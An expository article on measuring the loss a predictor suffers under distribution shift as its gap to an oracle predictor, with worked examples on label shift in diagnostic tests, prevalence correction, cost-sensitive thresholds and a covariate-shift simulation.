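# Measuring the loss from distribution shift as the gap to an oracle predictor

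## What the gap to an oracle predictor measures

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a predictor learned from and the data it is later used or tested on. It is common. For example, a hospital may install a risk model that learned from another hospital's patients, or a firm may train a classifier to tell favourable from hostile book reviews and then run it on reviews of kitchen appliances. Accuracy usually changes as a result, and it can change for two reasons. The new cases may be harder or easier for any predictor, or the predictor may rely on a pattern that holds less well in the new data, so that another predictor would do better on the same cases.

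A predictor can lose accuracy on new data because it fits that data poorly or because the new cases are harder to predict. Retraining can fix a poor fit but doesn't help with hard cases, which call for better inputs or lower expectations. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two causes, so researchers measure the gap between the predictor and the oracle, which is the best predictor available on the new data.

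### Risk, accuracy and the best available predictor

A predictor $f$ takes inputs $X$, such as a heart recording, and predicts a label $Y$, such as ill or healthy. A joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the frequency of each combination of inputs and label. The source distribution generates the training data, and the target distribution generates the data on which $f$ is used or tested.

A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is, and the risk of $f$ is its average loss, $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y,f(X))]$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Many predictors output a score instead of a label, and the usual measure for them is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which clinicians call the c-statistic). The AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above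 a random negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

The Bayes predictor picks the most probable label for each input, and no predictor with the same inputs can have higher accuracy. It still makes mistakes. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain reading are ill, the best guess for that reading is wrong for the other 30, and only an additional input could lower that number. The best possible accuracy therefore depends on which inputs the predictor sees. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) works out one oracle for predictors that see only a biomarker and another for those that also see a covariate such as age or body mass index, then compares each trained predictor with the oracle that has the same information.

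The set of models under consideration matters too. People search among linear classifiers, say, or neural networks of a certain size, and the Bayes predictor may not be among them. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, allow for this. They define the regret, or excess risk, of $f$ against the best member of a class $\mathcal{F}$:

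$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)=R_P(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(g).$$

In one of their examples, the task is to guess the mean of a fair coin flip scored 0 or 1, with squared error as the loss, and the class holds just two guesses, 0.3 and 0.6. These guesses have risks of 0.29 and 0.26, so the regret of 0.3 is 0.03. The true mean, 0.5, would have a risk of 0.25, so 0.3 is worse than the best guess of any kind by 0.04. The remaining 0.25 is noise that no guess removes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the same distinction for classifiers that may abstain. It counts Bayes noise and the limits of the model class as separate sources of error, and lists distribution shift as another, which better engineering could reduce.

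Whether a shift does any damage can depend on the class of predictors. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The Bayes predictor for the source is therefore still optimal for every input found in the source, and it has no shortfall on the target. But the best straight-line classifier for a curved boundary depends on where the data lie, so the best line on the source can do worse than a different line on the target.

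The oracle predictor is the best predictor under the target distribution for a specified set of inputs and class of models. Outside simulations, nobody knows the target distribution exactly, so researchers fit a model on target data to stand in for the oracle. This model may perform worse than the oracle, sometimes by a lot.

### Splitting a change in accuracy

Write $A_s$ and $A_t$ for accuracy on source and target, and $f^*_s$ and $f^*_t$ for the oracles of the two distributions. The trained predictor's shortfall in each place is

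$$G_s(f)=A_s(f^*_s)-A_s(f),\qquad G_t(f)=A_t(f^*_t)-A_t(f).$$

The oracle gap is $G_t(f)$. Moving terms across gives $A_s(f)=A_s(f^*_s)-G_s(f)$, and likewise for the target. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A_s(f)-A_t(f)=\big[A_s(f^*_s)-A_t(f^*_t)\big]+\big[G_t(f)-G_s(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in intrinsic difficulty, which is how much worse or better the oracle does on the target than on the source. It does not depend on the trained predictor. The second bracket is the loss from shift, which is how much the predictor's shortfall from the oracle has grown. It subtracts $G_s(f)$ because limited training data usually leave a predictor slightly below the best even on the source. If $f$ is optimal on the source, $G_s(f)$ is zero and the loss from shift equals the oracle gap on the target. The same split works for AUC because the derivation uses no property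 specific to accuracy.

The figures below are invented.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Harder target | Easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor on source | 90 | 90 |
| Oracle on source | 92 | 92 |
| Trained predictor on target | 78 | 90 |
| Oracle on target | 80 | 98 |
| Drop in accuracy | 12 | 0 |
| Change in difficulty | 12 | −6 |
| Oracle gap on target | 2 | 8 |
| Loss from shift | 0 | 6 |

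On the harder target, the best possible predictor would be only two points more accurate than the model, and that gap existed before the shift, even though the model's twelve-point fall in accuracy makes it look broken. On the easier target, the best possible predictor would be eight points more accurate, but a monitoring system that tracks accuracy would raise no alarm.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) already gives the identity in a slightly different form, source drop = target drop + in-domain difference. In its hypothetical example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, and one trained on C would score 70 on C. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points in both cases. The target drop, measured from the score of the model trained on the target domain,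 is 5 points for B and −5 for C. The in-domain difference is the remaining 10 points for B and 20 for C. This version has no $G_s$ because it uses the model's own source score as the source reference.

If $f$ belongs to the class, a true oracle can't perform worse than $f$, because $f$ was one of the candidates. A negative target drop, such as the minus 5 here, therefore means that the reference is a weak substitute for the oracle.

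Calderon and colleagues then measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, across 21 models and seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variance in the source drop and 6% of the variance in the target drop. Part of the 83% is due to arithmetic, because the source score is used to calculate both the in-domain difference and the source drop. The pattern is weaker where transfer is very poor. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the task is to identify a reviewer's opinion of particular product features, fine-tuned models lost about 23 points on average, and the in-domain difference accounted for only 27% of the variance in the source drop.

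Averaging over every ordered pair of domains removes the problem, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target and the differences in difficulty cancel. But many robustness studies test only on sets chosen for being hard. The differences in difficulty then don't cancel, and the source drop overstates the fault in the model.

Work on monitoring commonly uses a different split. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in average loss into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to outcome shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. This split identifies what changed in the data, but not whether anything could be done about it. A clinic that starts to receive more ambiguous cases has a covariate shift, and one whose diagnoses become noisier has an outcome shift, yet in both the most probable label for each input may stay the same. If it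 does, a predictor that was optimal before the shift is still optimal, and the entire drop in performance comes from the task becoming harder.

### Four yardsticks

Published studies mostly report one of four numbers.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target | $A_t(f)$ | How often is the model right here? |
| Drop from the source | $A_s(f)-A_t(f)$ | How wrong would a forecast from source accuracy be? |
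| Distance from a trend line | $A_t(f)-\beta(A_s(f))$ | Does the model do better here than others with equal source accuracy? |
| Oracle gap | $A_t(f^*_t)-A_t(f)$ | How much could another predictor with the same inputs add here? |

Target accuracy and the drop in accuracy can rank the same two models differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's target accuracy is one point higher, but its drop is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

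Taori and colleagues proposed "effective robustness" as a measure that does not reward a model merely for being good on the source. They plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a trend $\beta$ that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. The trend is a straight line after a logit (log-odds) transformation of both accuracies: $\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\mathrm{logit}\,x+b$. A model's effective robustness is how far its target accuracy is above the trend, so it depends on which models were used in the fit. It also depends on a single source test set, which, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out, is awkward when the models were trained on data from different sources.

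A model can score far above the trend line and still be inaccurate. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) trained image classifiers only on computer-generated pictures. These classifiers reached about 30% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and also did badly on four shifted test sets. Yet their effective robustness averaged 35.6 points, compared with 8.6 for classifiers trained on both real and generated pictures, which were far more accurate. On ObjectNet, one of the four shifted sets, it was 49.9 points. A classifier with accuracy below 49.9% can exceed its forecast by that much only if the forecast is negative, so the trend line seems to have been extended well beyond the models used to fit it.

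On a single target, with the inputs and model class fixed, every model is compared with the same oracle. The oracle gap is then a constant minus target accuracy, so it ranks models exactly as target accuracy does. In the example of Taori and colleagues, the 76% model is still ahead by one point. The gap therefore doesn't help someone who only has to choose between two models for one hospital. It is useful for deciding whether to keep looking for a third model, or for evaluating one model on several targets that differ in difficulty.

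The size of the shift can't replace any of the four. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on pretrained models for tabular data, writes the change in a fixed classifier's accuracy as an average over the source. Each mistake counts in proportion to $r-1$, where $r$ is how many times as common that kind of case is on the target as on the source. Two shifts of equal size can therefore have opposite effects on accuracy, if one moves cases into the region where the classifier errs and the other moves them out. Determining whether a better predictor would also err in that region requires a comparison with the oracle, because this calculation covers only the fixed classifier.

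### A family of targets

A single target gives only one gap, so to see how the gap varies, researchers construct a family of targets by changing one component of the source distribution and holding the others fixed. Blaas and colleagues do this with a covariate $V$, such as age group. They keep the frequency of disease within each group, $P(Y\mid V)$, and the distribution of the biomarker given disease and group, $P(X\mid Y,V)$, and vary only the target marginal $P(V)$. With two groups, each target is specified by one number $p$, the share of patients in the second group.

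The natural plot has $p$ on the horizontal axis and accuracy or AUC on the vertical axis. One curve shows the trained predictor, which stays fixed as $p$ changes, and another shows the oracle, which is recomputed for each $p$. The slope of the oracle curve reflects changing difficulty, and the vertical distance between the curves is the oracle gap.

A fixed predictor's accuracy follows a straight line as the share of older patients changes, because overall accuracy is the average of the two group accuracies weighted by $p$. For example, a hypothetical predictor that is right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones has an accuracy of 90% where a fifth of the patients are older and 75% where four fifths are. The oracle curve is the highest of all the predictors' lines at each point, so it can only be straight or bend upwards.

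Something useful follows for a predictor that is optimal on the source. Its line touches the oracle curve at the source value of $p$ and never rises above it, which means that the gap can only stay level or widen as the target moves away, in either direction. Unless the line is flat, though, accuracy goes up on one side. Anyone who tested only on that side could watch accuracy improve while the gap opened. (AUC does not follow straight lines, because it compares pairs of cases and the two members of a pair may come from different groups.)

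A family also has a worst member, and Agarwal and Zhang train predictors to keep the largest regret in the family small.

### Excess risk and transfer loss

Learning theory used the comparison with the best available predictor well before anyone applied it to shift. Its classical results limit excess risk when training and test data come from the same distribution. The extension is to measure excess risk under the target, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, do. Write $J_S$ and $J_T$ for the lowest achievable expected loss on source and target. For ordinary training, which minimises average loss on the source sample, they prove with high probability a bound of the form

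$$\text{excess loss on target}\;\le\;L\,d(P_S,P_T)+[J_S-J_T]+\text{estimation error}.$$

Here $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as they move. Li and colleagues call $J_S-J_T$ the "environment gap" and note that it does not depend on the learning algorithm. It is the first bracket of the identity in terms of loss, with the sign reversed. A harder target makes the environment gap negative and so tightens the bound, because the oracle also does worse on that target, which leaves less room for the predictor's loss to exceed the oracle's.

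Applied researchers came to the same subtraction by way of product reviews. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, adapted sentiment classifiers from one type of Amazon product to another. They reported how much of the "relative error due to adaptation" their method removed: 30% on average compared with an earlier version of the method, and 46% compared with a plain supervised classifier. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, wrote the quantity out as the transfer loss,

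$$t(S,T)=e(S,T)-e_b(T,T),$$

where $e(S,T)$ is the test error on domain $T$ after training on $S$, and $e_b(T,T)$ is the error of a baseline, a linear classifier on raw word features, trained and tested on $T$. They described it as the standard metric in the field. It is an oracle gap in errors, with the baseline as trained reference.

Glorot and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the transfer loss. Their larger collection had 22 product types of very unequal difficulty, and they judged the plain difference unsatisfactory there, so they added a transfer ratio, $e(S,T)/e_b(T,T)$, averaged over pairs. The difference doesn't show how large a loss is relative to the reference error. Five extra points double an error of 5% but increase an error of 20% by only a quarter. The other weakness was in the baseline used as the reference. On a smaller benchmark of four product types, they first learned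 general features from unlabelled reviews and then trained the classifier on one type. For every target, there was one source from which this classifier beat the baseline trained on the target itself, which made the transfer loss negative. The baseline used 1,600 labelled reviews and raw word features, and was far from an oracle.

The word "oracle" is also used in "oracle model selection", where researchers train many candidates on source data with different settings and keep the one that scores best on labelled target data. The target labels are used only to choose among the candidates, not to train them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports such results, allowing 20 evaluations on the target per algorithm, but does not accept the practice as valid benchmarking because it requires access to the test domain. That access can make the results overstate an algorithm's performance,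 while the cap of 20 can make them understate it by limiting how many settings the algorithm can try. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates the leakage of target information as the difference in test accuracy between selection on target data and selection on held-out source data. It recommends using several test domains at once, because settings that suit one target by luck are less likely to suit them all. Selecting on target data contaminates a score that is supposed to describe a source-trained method, whereas an oracle predictor can use target data openly because its score serves only as the reference.

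## A test used where the disease is rarer

A specialist clinic may find a disease in half of the patients it tests, while a screening programme finds it in one person in a hundred. When a test moves from the clinic to the programme, the prevalence, which is the share of people who have the disease, falls. If the sick patients in the two places resemble each other, and so do the healthy ones, only the prevalence changes. This is called label shift, and it means that the target has a new $P(Y)$ but keeps the source's $P(X\mid Y)$. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that label shift suits diagnosis, where a condition produces the findings. It doesn't suit weather forecasting, where today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain.

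When the model of label shift is simple enough, we can calculate the oracle from a formula instead of training it. The marker below is invented, and its figures are calculated directly.

### A marker with a fixed cut

Suppose a blood marker $X$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is +1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy. Write $\pi$ for prevalence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patient with reading $x$ is sick:

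$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=e^{2x}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The most accurate rule calls a patient sick when these odds exceed 1, which happens when the reading is above the cut

$$c(\pi)=-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With enough training data at 50% prevalence, a classifier puts its cut at 0. It then detects $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ of the sick (its sensitivity) and clears 84.1% of the healthy (its specificity), where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its accuracy is

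$$A=\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that accuracy is the same at any prevalence when sensitivity equals specificity. Here it is 84.1%. The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence either. The reading of a random sick patient minus that of a random healthy one has mean 2 and variance 2, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.921$.

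The oracle moves its cut as prevalence changes, and its accuracy is $\pi\,\Phi(1-c)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi(1+c)$.

| Prevalence | Oracle's cut | Trained classifier, accuracy % | Oracle, accuracy % | Oracle gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 84.1 | 93.0 | 8.9 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 84.1 | 99.0 | 14.9 |

This classifier's accuracy and AUC stay the same when prevalence falls to 10%, even though its loss from shift is 8.9 points. Accuracy doesn't change because the task also becomes 8.9 points easier, as there is less doubt about most patients. Among 1,000 patients, the classifier makes 159 errors, missing 16 of the 100 who are sick and raising 143 false alarms. The oracle makes 70 errors, missing 54 sick patients and raising 16 false alarms.

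The opposite move, from 10% prevalence to 50%, looks much worse. A classifier trained at 10% prevalence uses a cutoff of 1.10 and has an accuracy of 93.0%. At 50% prevalence it correctly clears 98.2% of the healthy but detects only 46.1% of the sick, so its accuracy falls to 72.1%. The oracle's accuracy also falls, from 93.0% to 84.1%. Of the 20.9 points the classifier loses, 8.9 therefore come from the harder task and 12.0 are loss from shift. If the same classifier moves to a population with 1% prevalence instead, its accuracy rises to 97.7%, but this is more than a point below the oracle's.

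### Why AUC cannot show the gap

AUC depends only on the order in which a score ranks patients. The trained classifier ranks them by $x$. The oracle ranks them by its log-odds, $2x+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which puts them in the same order because the prevalence term is the same for everyone. The oracle's AUC is therefore also 0.921, and a gap measured in AUC is zero at every prevalence. The oracle's whole advantage is in where it puts the threshold, and the threshold plays no part in the AUC. (AUC does change when patients within each group become more or less alike, as with the brain-injury risk scores discussed later.)

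Flores and colleagues prove a result that makes clear what AUC does measure. If a score gives correct probabilities, its AUC equals its average accuracy over a range of prevalences, with the threshold reset to the best value for each one. The range comes from the model's own scores: draw a patient from a population in which half are sick, take the predicted probability $t$, and use $1-t$ as the prevalence. (The theorem as printed has a factor of ½ in front of the average. That must be a slip, since a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of 1 at every prevalence.)

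For the blood marker, the oracle's accuracy is the accuracy with the threshold reset at each prevalence. The AUC of 0.921 is the average of that accuracy over the range of prevalences, while the classifier with a fixed threshold stays at 84.1%. The difference of 8.0 points is the classifier's average oracle gap. AUC therefore describes a test whose users reset the threshold at every site. Flores and colleagues add that nobody chooses the range of prevalences and that it differs between models, so two models' AUCs may be averages over different populations.

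### Correcting the probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability, and a user who knows the new prevalence can correct it without retraining. Let $p$ be the probability of disease for a patient at the source prevalence $\pi_s$, and $p'$ the probability for the same findings at the target prevalence $\pi_t$. Write $r(x)=P(x\mid Y=1)/P(x\mid Y=0)$ for how much more common the findings are in the sick than in the healthy. Bayes' rule gives

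$$\frac{p}{1-p}=r(x)\,\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s},\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=r(x)\,\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}.$$

Under label shift $r(x)$ is the same in both equations, so dividing the second by the first removes it:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Solving for the probability gives

$$p'=\frac{p\,\pi_t/\pi_s}{p\,\pi_t/\pi_s+(1-p)(1-\pi_t)/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

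Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula and says that it relaxes one of the most basic assumptions in machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population. With more than two classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, show that if the original probabilities are exact and predicting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, no other scorer has a lower expected loss under the new shares.

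At 50% prevalence, a patient with a marker value of 0.5 has disease odds of $e^{1}=2.72$, or a probability of 73%, so the classifier calls the patient sick. At 10% prevalence, the correction divides the odds by 9, which lowers the probability to 23%, so the patient is classified as healthy. The corrected probability exceeds one half when the marker is above 1.10. With this cutoff, the corrected classifier is the same as the oracle, so the correction closes the whole 8.9-point gap.

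### When the correction falls short

The correction assumes that the source probabilities are right, which good performance on the source doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model doubles every log-odds, reporting $4x$ where $2x$ is correct. At 50% prevalence its decision threshold is still $x = 0$, so its accuracy and AUC are unchanged. After correction for 10% prevalence, its threshold is 0.55 instead of 1.10. Accuracy rises from 84.1% to 91.3%, which closes 7.1 points of the 8.9-point gap. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall that remains after their own rescaling method, and this bound grows with the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Rescaling can't fix some errors. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that if a model gives the right answer a probability of zero, that probability is still zero after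 correction.

The source prevalence can also be the wrong number to put in the formula. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) warns that the class proportions in the training data need not match the proportions a model effectively assumes. A small labelled sample from the target avoids this problem. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the prevalence in the sample. However, this method can't be used until the sample's outcomes are known, which means a long wait for an endpoint such as survival at two years.

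Without labels, one has to estimate the target prevalence from the inputs. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives a widely used procedure. It corrects the model's probabilities using a guessed prevalence, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. If the model's original probabilities are wrong, the estimate can settle on the wrong prevalence no matter how much data there is.

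A cruder adjustment, which moves the cut to the average reading of the new patients, can lower accuracy. Using the same model of two normal distributions, Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that this rule moves the cut in the wrong direction when only prevalence changes. At 10% prevalence, the average marker reading is −0.8 but the best cut is +1.10. Moving the cut to −0.8 lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 61.8%. The same rule would be right if half the patients were sick and a faulty instrument had lowered every reading by 0.8. Accuracy would then rise from 77.2% to 84.1%. The average reading is the same in both situations, so a user can't tell from it which adjustment to make.

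The label shift assumption may not hold. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found, in a large sample of diagnostic studies, that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Under pure label shift, a test with a fixed threshold would show neither trend. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no systematic effect on sensitivity. They think this is probably because the spectrum of patients changes along with prevalence. The prevalence correction cannot account for such a change, which requires a new oracle fitted to the new patients.

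Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care, in a public sample of American patients. Accuracy and AUC were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but both measures were misleading. When the researchers held mortality equal in the two groups, accuracy was lower for African American patients across the range of mortality rates. They also compared the score with a perfectly recalibrated version of itself, which is an oracle for a narrow class of models. The score separated patients who died from those who survived better among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were badly off. Recalibration would have gained almost nothing for Caucasian patients. The sample is too small to support conclusions about the full data, since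 about a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of patients died.

### A fake-news classifier with a high AUC

The same pattern occurs outside medicine. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a linear text classifier to separate newswire articles from articles by outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In a test on topics absent from the training data, 11.9% of the articles were fake, compared with 46.1% in the standard test. AUC fell only slightly, from 0.9995 to 0.987, but F1, which combines precision (the share of articles classified as fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that are classified as fake), fell from 0.991 to 0.807. A fine-tuned language model did worse, calling almost everything fake, with an F1 of 0.259 and an AUC of 0.965.

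Choosing the best threshold for the linear classifier's scores would raise its F1 from 0.807 to 0.889. Leaving the threshold unchanged and removing real articles until fakes again make up 46.1% of the test set raises F1 to 0.943. Verma therefore attributes most of the fall in F1 to the changed share of fakes and a badly placed threshold.

But label shift alone would have lowered F1 only slightly. In the standard test, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles. If that rate and the recall had stayed the same, an 11.9% share of fakes would have lowered F1 to about 0.97. The published precision and recall imply that the false alarm rate rose to about 5.5% on the new topics. Because real articles outnumbered fakes there by more than seven to one, these false alarms lowered precision to 0.70.

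Verma also reports that average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma treats this as a real loss of discrimination because the measure does not require choosing a threshold. But average precision depends on the share of fakes. A random ranking scores about 0.46 in the standard test and 0.12 on the new topics, so some of the fall may reflect fakes being rarer there.

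An oracle comparison would show how much better another classifier could do on the new topics. Verma fitted no model on those topics alone, but the standard test gives a rough lower limit on the gap. In that test, a classifier of the same type, trained on a random sample of all topics, made 68 errors on 7,766 articles. About 2,200 of those articles should belong to the topics held out in the other test. Even if all 68 errors fell on those 2,200, the error rate there would be about 3%. The classifier that had never seen the topics was wrong on 5.4% of the articles about them, so its oracle gap in accuracy is at least about two points. A model trained on the new topics and tested with 11.9% fakes would give a closer estimate and reference values for F1 and average precision.

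### Unequal costs

A clinician might object that accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare disease. At 1% prevalence, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right 99.0% of the time. The oracle that maximizes accuracy is only 0.05 percentage points better and misses nine in ten sick patients, so it is a poor target for a screening test.

The objection is fair, but it applies to accuracy and not to the comparison with an oracle, which works for any loss. Suppose a missed case costs as much as $k$ false alarms. Elkan shows that the cheapest rule then calls a patient sick when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+k)$. For the marker, this puts the cut at

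$$c=-\tfrac12\ln\frac{k\,\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For syphilis, Flores and colleagues put the cost of a missed case at 10 to 100 times that of unnecessary treatment, and use 30 as a representative value. With $k=30$, the 1% row of the earlier table becomes the following for 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are sick. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Rule | Cut | Sick missed | False alarms | Total cost |
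|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 50% for accuracy | 0 | 1.6 | 157 | 205 |
| Trained at 50% for these costs | −1.70 | 0.03 | 751 | 752 |
| Oracle for accuracy | 2.30 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 271 |
| Oracle for these costs | 0.60 | 3.4 | 55 | 158 |

The clinician is right that the oracle for accuracy is a bad guide here, since its loss is higher than that of the classifier it was supposed to improve on. But the classifier still has a gap of 47 units to the oracle that minimizes loss. A classifier designed to minimize the same loss at 50% prevalence would have done far worse after the move. It flags three quarters of the healthy patients, and its total loss of 752 is more than the 300 from treating nobody. All four rules rank patients by the same marker, so they have the same AUC of 0.921.

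Prevalence and cost enter the formula only through the product $k\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that, in general, the best classifier stays the same as long as this product does. A lower prevalence and a higher cost of missed cases can therefore offset each other. At 10% prevalence, if a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, the product is 1 and the oracle's cut returns to 0. The classifier trained for accuracy at 50% prevalence then has no gap in cost, despite its 8.9-point gap in accuracy.

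## A diagnostic model and a changing mix of patients

In the prevalence example, sick patients at the new site resembled sick patients at the old one. This is usually no longer true when the mix of ages or weights changes, because age and weight affect both who falls ill and the test results of sick and healthy patients. Blaas and colleagues at Apple simulated this situation with a model simple enough that the oracle can be written as a formula.

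The model has three variables: the disease $Y$, a biomarker $X$ such as a heart recording, and a covariate $V$ such as age or body mass index. Both the disease and the covariate affect the biomarker. But many published diagnostic models use $X$ alone, even when the dataset records age or sex.

### Two causal structures

In the first structure, $V$ causes $Y$. Excess weight, for instance, can thicken the heart muscle, and it also alters the heart recording. If a clinic starts to see heavier patients, only the target marginal $P_t(V)$ changes, and everything within each weight group stays as it was:

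$$P_t(X,Y,V)=P(X\mid Y,V)\,P(Y\mid V)\,P_t(V).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of disease for a patient whose reading and covariate are both known:

$$P_t(y\mid x,v)=\frac{P(x\mid y,v)\,P(y\mid v)\,P_t(v)}{\sum_{y'}P(x\mid y',v)\,P(y'\mid v)\,P_t(v)}.$$

The factor $P_t(v)$ cancels, and nothing that remains depends on the target. A model that learned $P(Y\mid X,V)$ correctly on the source is therefore optimal for every mix of the same groups. Without $V$, the probability is an average over the groups:

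$$P_t(y\mid x)=\sum_v P(y\mid x,v)\,P_t(v\mid x),\qquad P_t(v\mid x)\propto P(x\mid v)\,P_t(v).$$

The weights in this average change with $P_t(v)$, so a model that learned $P(Y\mid X)$ becomes outdated except in special cases, such as when the reading is enough to determine the patient's group.

In the second structure, $V$ does not cause $Y$, but they are associated because something else affects both. A hospital's referral habits might bring in mostly women with pneumonia and mostly men without it. At another hospital, the association could be weaker or reversed. The family of targets keeps the prevalence $P(Y)$ fixed and varies $P_t(V\mid Y)$. Because $P_t(V\mid Y)$ depends on $y$, it does not cancel in Bayes' rule, and in general neither $P(Y\mid X,V)$ nor $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. Blaas and colleagues point out that a fixed prevalence is often unrealistic in medicine, since an older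 population has more heart disease.

Anyone with some outcomes from the target can check which structure is plausible by measuring how common the disease is within each group. If those frequencies match the ones in the source, the first structure remains possible. This check preceded the experiment on real heart recordings.

### A marker that reverses its meaning

In the simulation, $V$ is 0 or 1, and the marker follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that depends on both $V$ and $Y$. The paper leaves $V$ abstract, but we can think of patients with $V=1$ as older. The printed parameters of Scenario 1 are as follows.

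| Group | Share ill | Mean marker, ill | Mean marker, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger ($V=0$) | 80% | 1 | −1 |
| Older ($V=1$) | 90% | −3 | 3 |

A high reading suggests illness in younger patients and health in older ones. Few real markers behave like this, but the scenario is designed so that ignoring $V$ causes a large loss. A reading of 1.5 means a 98.8% chance of illness in a younger patient and a 0.1% chance in an older one. If the patient's age is unknown, the chance is 96% on the source (where 40% of patients are older), 84% where 80% are older, and 0.1% where all are.

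The model with $V$ uses a separate cutoff for each age group. It classifies younger patients as ill if their reading is above −0.69 and older patients as ill if their reading is below 0.37. The X-only model must use one rule for everybody. After training on the source, it classifies a patient as ill unless the reading is between −1.25 and −0.89 or above 3.24.

Blaas and colleagues plotted accuracy and AUC as curves, estimated from 65,536 simulated patients per target. The accuracies below instead come from a hand calculation using the parameters printed in the paper.

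| Share of older patients | X-only model, % | X-only oracle, % | Model with $V$, % | Oracle with $V$, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| 40% (source) | 85.1 | 85.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 80% | 89.7 | 92.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 100% | 92.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

As the share of older patients rises above 40%, the X-only model's accuracy goes up by seven points, but its oracle's goes up by fifteen, so a gap of eight points opens. The accuracy of the model with $V$ varies about as much across the range, by 11 points, but it has no gap at any share of older patients. A hospital that judged robustness by steady accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the model with $V$.

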